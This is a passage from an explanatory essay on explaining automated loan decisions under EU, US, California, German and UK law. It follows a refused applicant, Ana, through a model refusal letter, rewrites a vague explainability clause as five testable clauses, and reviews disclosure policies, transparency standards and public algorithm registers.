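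The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The experts judged compliance largely by whether an explanation would help the customer exercise her rights. By that measure, a chart of SHAP values has an obvious gap, since it doesn't show her where to object or what the reviewer can change. The experts also raised the conflict of interest between the bank, which chooses the explanation method, and the customer, who has to rely on it.

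Nine questionnaires can't show what lawyers in general think, and the researchers chose the experts deliberately. They also designed the study before the AI Act included a right to an explanation, and they considered only the text of the GDPR. Some countries, including France and Hungary, go further and have written explicit rights to an explanation of automated decisions into national law.

In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya, Huber and others derived requirements for explanations from data protection law, company directors' duty to check whether advice is plausible, and product safety and liability law. Each area called for different properties, and existing methods fell short, especially in correctness and in indicating how certain an explanation is. For instance, a director deciding whether to trust a scoring model needs evidence about thousands of loans,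 while Ana needs a correct explanation of the decision on her loan. The lender therefore can't assume that software it bought for internal checks will also produce lawful letters.

### Reasons under US law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused credit applicant to an explanation whether or not the decision was automated. The lender must normally notify her within 30 days of receiving her complete application, and must either give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. "You did not reach a qualifying score" is not a sufficient reason. If the decision relied on a credit report, the lender must also tell her which agency supplied it and how to dispute errors.

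This rule produces a short, prompt list of reasons, but it can be uninformative. The official commentary on Regulation B says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against her. Ana's notice could read only "late payments, place of residence, income, savings". She would learn that her address mattered, which is more than she learned from the EU privacy notice, but not that correcting two of the items would get her the loan.

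The ranking of the reasons also depends on the method, and the commentary allows at least two. The lender can compare Ana's points for each item with those of the average applicant, or with those of applicants who only just qualified. Suppose that applicants who only just qualified averaged 45 in income, 4 in savings and 0.75 late payments, and that half of them lived in district D.

| Item | Points below the average applicant | Points below those who just qualified |
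|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 |
| Savings | 20 | 10 |
| Late payment | 30 | 10 |
| District D | 24 | 15 |

By the first method, Ana's main problem is the late payment, and by the second it is her income. Both notices would be lawful, and each would be correct by the method it used. A lender that gave only two reasons could choose the second method and leave out the late payment, which is the item she could most easily prove wrong.

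California has added a right that looks more like the European one. Its privacy agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing or jobs, in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A business must give notice before it uses the technology, and in many cases must let people opt out. If a person asks, the business must explain the logic in a way that lets her understand how the system processed her data to produce an output about her, and must also explain how it used that output.

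The advance notice serves the autonomy meaning of explainability better than Article 15(1)(h) does. But a California business may leave trade secrets out of its explanation without first submitting them to an authority. The state's privacy law also exempts much of the data that federal financial and credit reporting laws cover, so many loan applicants must still rely on the federal notice.

### A reply to Ana

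The following letter assumes that Ana's lender decided automatically, that the Consumer Credit Directive applies and that the lender has given up any claim to secrecy.

> 1. We refused your loan application. A program calculated your score and compared it with our threshold. No employee took part in the decision.
> 2. The program used your income of €30,000, your savings of €2,000, your address in district D, and one late payment in March, reported by the credit agency named below.
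> 3. Every applicant starts with 500 points. Your income added 60 and your savings added 10. The late payment took off 40 and your address took off 30. Your score was therefore 500, and we approve applications that score at least 560.
> 4. Without the late payment you would have scored 540, and with an address outside district D you would have scored 530. With both changes you would have scored 570, and we would have approved the loan.
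> 5. If nothing else changes, you would also qualify with an income of €42,000 and savings of €11,000. We will keep the same formula and threshold until 30 June 2027.
> 6. We do not report refusals to credit agencies, and you can apply again at any time.
> 7. The program uses only the four items above, so it leaves out other facts that may matter, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Its result will be wrong if any of the four items is wrong.
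> 8. If you think that an item is wrong or should not count, you can write to Maria Keller at the address below. She can correct your record, set aside any deduction and approve the loan. She will consider all your objections together and reply within 14 days.
> 9. You can also complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

| Paragraph | Meaning | GDPR | Consumer Credit Directive | AI Act, if it applies |
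|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | causal | automated decision exists | effect on the decision | role of the system |
| 2 | data-use | which data | part of the assessment | main elements |
| 3 | causal | how the program used the data | logic | main elements |
| 4 | causal | one accepted way to explain | logic | – |
| 5 | autonomy | – | – | – |
| 6 | autonomy | consequences | – | – |
| 7 | contestability | – | risks | – |
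| 8 | contestability | Article 22(3) | own view and review | – |
| 9 | contestability | right to complain | – | – |

None of the three rights requires paragraph 5, but Ana may find it the most useful if the refusal turns out to be correct. Its figures give a score of 569, which leaves a margin for a slightly lower income. No paragraph gives access to source code, which none of the rights requires.

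A lender with a more complicated model could keep most of the letter, but would have to replace paragraph 3 with a plain description of the main factors and test the changes in paragraph 4 on the live system. If a loan officer made the decision, the lender would have to say so in paragraph 1 and include the officer's own reasons in the letter.

The letter explains what the deduction for district D did to Ana's score but doesn't justify it. If the lender has no evidence to support counting her address, it should remove the deduction, not just leave the justification out of the letter. In Germany, it may have to remove the deduction regardless. A new provision on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on 20 November 2026. The industry association Bitkom (2026) had objected in February that the draft banned the use of address data without exception. A German lender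 should therefore check whether the final text allows the deduction before it tells an applicant that her address lowered her score by 30 points.

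## Writing a requirement that can be tested

The lender had to piece together its reply to Ana from several laws and court rulings because none of them fully sets out what a good answer contains. Someone drafting a new law, contract or internal policy can spare the lender that work. Writing "The system shall be explainable" is not enough, because it gives a lender and a regulator no agreed way to settle a dispute over whether the lender complied.

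Even requirements that officials have reviewed for years can be hard to test. In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen and colleagues examined which items a competent expert could verify in two checklists for governments that buy AI, one from Canada and one from the World Economic Forum. Monitoring a system is fairly easy once somebody has specified a metric. But Canada's directive requires a "meaningful explanation" of a decision, and according to the paper, the biggest question such rules raise is what that phrase means.

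### One clause rewritten five ways

A testable clause specifies the recipient, the material, the time, the test, the pass mark and the remedy for failure. For Ana's lender, the drafter could replace the single sentence with any of these:

> 1. *Data-use.* With every decision, the lender shall send the applicant a list of the data about her that it used, with the source and purpose of each item. Once a year, an independent tester shall give 50 volunteers the facts about an invented applicant and a list with one false entry. At least 45 must find the false entry and name its source and purpose. If fewer do, the lender shall rewrite the list within 30 days and send the new version to everyone it refused that year.
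> 2. *Code-access.* Within ten working days of a written request, the lender shall give the regulator's auditor the source code, the weights and the stored records of 200 past decisions that the auditor chooses. The auditor shall rerun them. All 200 scores must match the records, and the files must match the fingerprints that the lender deposited before it made those decisions. If either check fails, the lender may not refuse anyone because of a score until it has fixed the cause.
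> 3. *Causal.* With every refusal, the lender shall send the applicant a letter explaining how each item affected her score, what the threshold was and which changes would have led to approval. Twice a year, the tester shall ask 100 people who have read such a letter, and 100 who know only that the lender refused, to predict the live system's results for ten altered records. The first group must get at least 80% right and beat the second by at least 20 percentage points. After two failures in a row, the lender shall switch to a model that people can read.
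> 4. *Autonomy.* The lender shall publish what it takes into account before anyone applies. It shall give each refused applicant two routes to approval that stay valid for 12 months, or tell her that it knows of none. A month later, the tester shall ask 50 refused applicants what their options are, and at least 40 must answer correctly. The lender must approve everyone who completes a route in time and whose record has not otherwise worsened. If it refuses such a person, it shall reverse the refusal within a week.
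> 5. *Contestability.* An applicant may object within 60 days to a named reviewer, who can correct her record, set aside any deduction and approve the loan. The reviewer shall reply within 14 days. Once a year, the tester shall give 40 volunteers invented refusals, 30 of them wrong, and let them use the ordinary procedure. The lender must reverse at least 27 of the 30 and no more than one of the other ten. If it fails, an outside reviewer shall re-examine that year's refusals at the lender's expense.

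The drafter chooses the pass marks but should take the sample size into account. Suppose the lender passes if at least 45 of 50 volunteers find the false entry in its list. If only 80% of all readers can find it, the lender will still pass about 5% of the time by luck. If 90% can, which is the required share, it will fail about 38% of the time. To pass reliably, it has to aim for about 95%. A larger sample would reduce the effect of chance but cost more.

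The remedies above suit a law. In a purchasing contract, the remedy might be a lower price or a right to cancel, and an internal policy should name someone who can stop the launch. A lender that buys its model also needs a version of the second clause in its contract with the supplier, or it will have nothing to give the auditor. Training data needs a separate clause because the people who would read about it are mostly regulators and outside researchers.

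### Two disclosure policies, five tests

Suppose the lender is choosing between two policies. Under the first, it publishes its program, weights and threshold, along with a datasheet for its loan records. It also lets auditors rerun stored decisions, but applicants learn only whether they got the loan. Under the second, it publishes nothing, but gives each refused applicant one short reason and the name of the credit agency that reported it. Ana's reason is "a late payment in March", and she can appeal to a reviewer who rechecks the whole file.

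| Test | Publish everything technical | Short reason and appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Data-use | Fails: Ana can't see the late payment on her file | Fails: she sees the late payment but not the other three items |
| Code-access | Passes | Fails: no auditor can rerun a decision |
| Causal | Passes for an expert who has her record, fails for Ana | Fails: she expects approval without the late payment, but would score 540 |
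| Autonomy | Fails: she plans with the wrong record | Fails: she waits for the late payment to expire, and the lender refuses her again |
| Contestability | Fails: nobody hears objections | Passes for errors that the letter reveals |

The first column shows an autonomy failure even though Ana could look up the formula. She believes she has never paid late, so she calculates that she scored 540 and needs an income of 40. She finds a better-paid job, applies again and scores only 520.

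Each policy fails a test that the other passes, so code-access and contestability are separate. For each remaining pair, it is also possible to pass either test and fail the other, although showing this for some pairs requires a different lender.

| Pair | Passes the first, fails the second | Passes the second, fails the first |
|---|---|---|
| Data-use and code-access | Ana gets her full file, but no auditor gets the program | An auditor reruns the program, but Ana never sees her file |
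| Data-use and causal | Ana sees her address on the list, but not the 30 points | Ana sees her points, but not who reported the late payment |
| Data-use and autonomy | Ana gets her file, but no route to a loan | Ana gets routes that work, but not the source of the late payment |
| Data-use and contestability | Ana finds the false entry, but nobody can correct it | A reviewer rechecks every refusal unasked, but Ana never sees her file |
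| Code-access and causal | An auditor reruns a neural network that nobody understands | Ana gets her table of points, but the code is secret |
| Code-access and autonomy | The code is public, but nobody works out routes from it | The routes work, but the code is secret |
| Code-access and contestability | The code is public, but there is no reviewer | The reviewer reverses errors, but the code is secret |
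| Causal and autonomy | Ana learns her points only after moving to district D | One route works, but Ana can't predict the effect of any other change |
| Causal and contestability | Ana knows what the late payment cost her, but nobody can restore the points | An officer reconsiders refusals by an opaque model |
| Autonomy and contestability | Ana gets a route to a loan she should already have | The lender reverses wrong refusals, but people it rightly refused learn nothing |

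Some of the tests are still hard to pass without also passing others. If Ana gets neither her data nor reasons, the appeal works only if the reviewer finds every error unprompted, so a drafter who wants contestability should normally include the first and third clauses as well. The autonomy clause depends on the causal meaning in a different way. The lender must know how its model would respond before it can promise Ana a route, but Ana can follow the route without understanding why it works. Telling her that a late payment lowered her score by 40 points also tells her that the payment is on her file, so a causal explanation always discloses some data.

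None of the applicant's tests requires access to the code. But an auditor who has the code and weights can check whether the letters are faithful, which applicants can't easily do.

### Openness and gaming

Lenders often object that applicants would game a published formula. Cofone and Strandburg define gaming narrowly, as socially undesirable behaviour that earns people good outcomes they don't deserve. Ana would be gaming the formula under this definition if she borrowed €12,000 from her brother for a week, but not if she saved it, because the savings would presumably make her a safer borrower. The lender could prevent such gaming without secrecy by counting her average balance over six months.

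Secrecy can also backfire, because applicants who can't see the rule will guess. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, modelled a decision-maker who faces one applicant after another, each able to make limited changes to their record. They compared the standard version, in which applicants see the current rule, with one in which applicants see only past rules and respond to a weighted average of them. Each rule in the average counts γ times as much as the one after it. Hiding the rule multiplied the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ) or by k, depending on the conditions, where k is the largest number of different records that applicants could alter to look the same. With γ = 0.9, the first factor is 10. One reason is that applicants who guess wrong may change their records even when it doesn't help them, which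 gives the decision-maker misleading information.

These results assume that decision-makers don't randomise and that some rule would classify everyone correctly. They show that hiding a rule can hurt the decision-maker, but not that it would hurt Ana's lender. Secrecy makes more sense for a fraud filter that flags transfers above a certain amount, since fraudsters who knew the amount would stay just below it.

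A reasonable clause would make disclosure the default and let the lender withhold a detail only if it shows that applicants could easily exploit that detail without becoming safer borrowers. Cofone and Strandburg add that a decision-maker can publish its error rates for different groups without helping anyone game the system. If those rates differ greatly, they would presume that the decision-maker has to disclose more, unless it can justify the difference.

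### Training data and privacy

A description of the training data can expose the people in it. Suppose the lender's datasheet shows four borrowers from district D, three of whom defaulted. Their neighbours might guess who they are. But the drafter can't let the lender omit the number, because the small number makes the deduction suspect. Reporting "fewer than ten borrowers" would warn the public without revealing much about anyone, and the regulator could inspect the records.

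If more data is published, outside researchers might find problems the regulator misses. But the borrowers gave their data to get a loan and probably never expected it to be published. Removing their names may not protect them. In its checklist, the World Economic Forum tells buyers to handle anonymised data as carefully as the original. Shen and colleagues see a similar risk in explanations that show people examples from the training data.

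### Detail and comprehension

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) compares explaining AI to a neuroscience professor explaining a new finding. The professor gives a colleague the technical details, a student the main points, and friends something simpler still. The full version is more accurate but of little use to the friends, and the simplest one leaves out details that matter to the colleague.

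A drafter can require both, with a short letter for everyone and the full account on request. The prediction test should then apply to the short letter, because most people will read nothing else. The lender can shorten the letter until readers' predictions fall close to the pass mark. A letter that said only "A late payment in March" would be too short, because readers would wrongly predict approval if the payment had been on time.

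### Accuracy and simplicity

The World Economic Forum also warns buyers in its checklist that decision trees are easier to explain than neural networks but might predict less well. Some evidence supports Rudin's view that readable models do about as well on data in tables, such as loan records. Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of readable additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 such datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

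Newer opaque models may have changed this. In 2025, the developers of TabPFN, a neural network trained on artificial tables, reported that it beat earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. In 2023, Shen and colleagues considered readable models for images and audio to be still at an early stage.

The drafter can therefore make the provider measure the loss of accuracy for each use. For example, the clause could require a lender to train a readable model on the same data, and allow an opaque model only if it results in at least five fewer defaults per 1,000 approved loans. In the earlier example, the readable model led to 300 defaults among 10,000 approved loans and the opaque model to 290. That is only one fewer per 1,000, so the lender would have to use the readable model. A hospital might set a much lower threshold, because a missed cancer does more harm than a bad loan.

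### What technical standards measure

A drafter can save work by citing a published standard, but the clause may still need a pass mark. The closest thing to a pass mark is in IEEE 7001, a transparency standard published by an international engineering association in March 2022. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which sets levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For two of these groups, the levels for robots were roughly as follows.

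| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual | A recording of the robot's surroundings |
| 2 | An interactive manual or simulation | A time-stamped log of inputs, commands and actions |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes major decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
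| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The levels are easy to check because an assessor only has to determine whether the feature is there. The draft's definition of transparency does require honest information, but the levels don't measure how many users understand the answers or can predict anything from them.

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a manual might be enough. Winfield and colleagues call a bare statement of compliance misleading. A contract should therefore state the group and the level. It should also give reasons for not requiring the higher levels, as the paper does in its example of a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals. The choice of group matters for Ana because the loan officer uses the lender's system and she doesn't. A requirement of "level 4 for users" might give the officer a what-if function without giving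 Ana any explanation.

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), covers what different groups, including auditors, regulators and the people a system affects, need from explanations. It also describes explanation methods and their properties, which could help a drafter choose a method. But it offers guidance, so the requirement "shall follow TS 6254" would not give the tester a score to check.

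NIST's four principles are useful mainly because they separate questions that drafters tend to merge. The first requires a system to supply some evidence or reason but sets no standard for its quality, so "your score was too low" would probably pass. Clarity and faithfulness come under other principles. Phillips and colleagues also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from that of the decision. A letter that faithfully reports a deduction for someone else's late payment accurately explains a wrong decision. Researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy in 2021, so the third clause above specifies its own.

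### Public registers

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), first published in November 2021, is a template that public bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools in a public register. The template has a plain-language summary for the public and a second tier with details for experts, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*.

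The register grew slowly at first. In November 2025, a minister said it had over 36 published records, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). By April 2026 it had 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, which also reports that the government met its target of publishing records for all the tools it had identified in its departments by the end of 2025. That target did not cover the departments' associated public bodies.

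The share of all tools that the 125 records cover is unknown. In February 2026 the minister told Parliament that the government has no single mechanism for counting the AI tools it uses (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). In the same answer, the minister described an enforcement method that other drafters could copy. The standard is mandatory for departments and many other public bodies under government policy, not law. Before a team receives a budget for a tool within the standard's scope, it must commit to publishing a record. Because a team could make that commitment and then not publish, it would be safer to hold back part of the money until the record is online.

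An ATRS record describes a tool rather than individual decisions made with it. If a public agency refused Ana a benefit, she might learn from the register that it used an algorithm and roughly how the algorithm works, but not what was on her file. Suppliers have to provide information for the records, with exemptions for commercially sensitive details.

Australia's experience suggests a clause should also specify where to publish. Australian government agencies have had to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025. A year later, researchers found that many agencies' statements were hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

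Another approach is to let more people ask for material. *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* argues that standards under the EU's AI Act should entitle affected people, and civil society groups acting for them, to request explanations, test results and impact assessments. Ana may have no use for the results of a prediction test, but a consumer group could use them to show that the lender's letters don't work.

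### Dropping the word or keeping it

A drafter who names the five duties may not need the word "explainability" at all. One reason to drop it is that people read different duties into it, and a lender will tend to choose the cheapest. The definition can change even within one standard. The draft of IEEE 7001 defined explainability as how far non-experts can access a system's internal state and decision-making. The final version, as quoted by the telecoms company Orange, defines it as how easily someone can understand the information made available to them. Under the second definition, a lender could disclose very little and still score well if the disclosure was clear.

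Lawmakers can also write requirements without using the word "explainability". Since 5 February 2026, people in the UK have had the right to receive information about significant decisions based solely on automated processing, make representations about them, obtain human intervention and contest them. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, lists these safeguards but notes that they don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the outcome.

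This gap is also a reason to keep a broad term. Some people will need an explanation that the drafter of a list of named duties didn't foresee. A common heading also helps drafters remember duties they might otherwise forget. In the Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability*, for example, someone who looks up how to give reasons for a decision will also find advice on naming a person who can review it. ISO/IEC keeps "explainability" as an umbrella term because regulators use several labels for overlapping requirements, and companies need guidance that covers them all.

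On balance, the arguments support dropping the word "explainability" from clauses that impose duties but keeping it in titles and statements of purpose. A drafter can do both by defining the word as compliance with the numbered clauses, so that it adds no further duty. To cover needs that nobody foresaw, the drafter can add a duty to answer any written question about a decision within 30 days, or to give a reason for declining.
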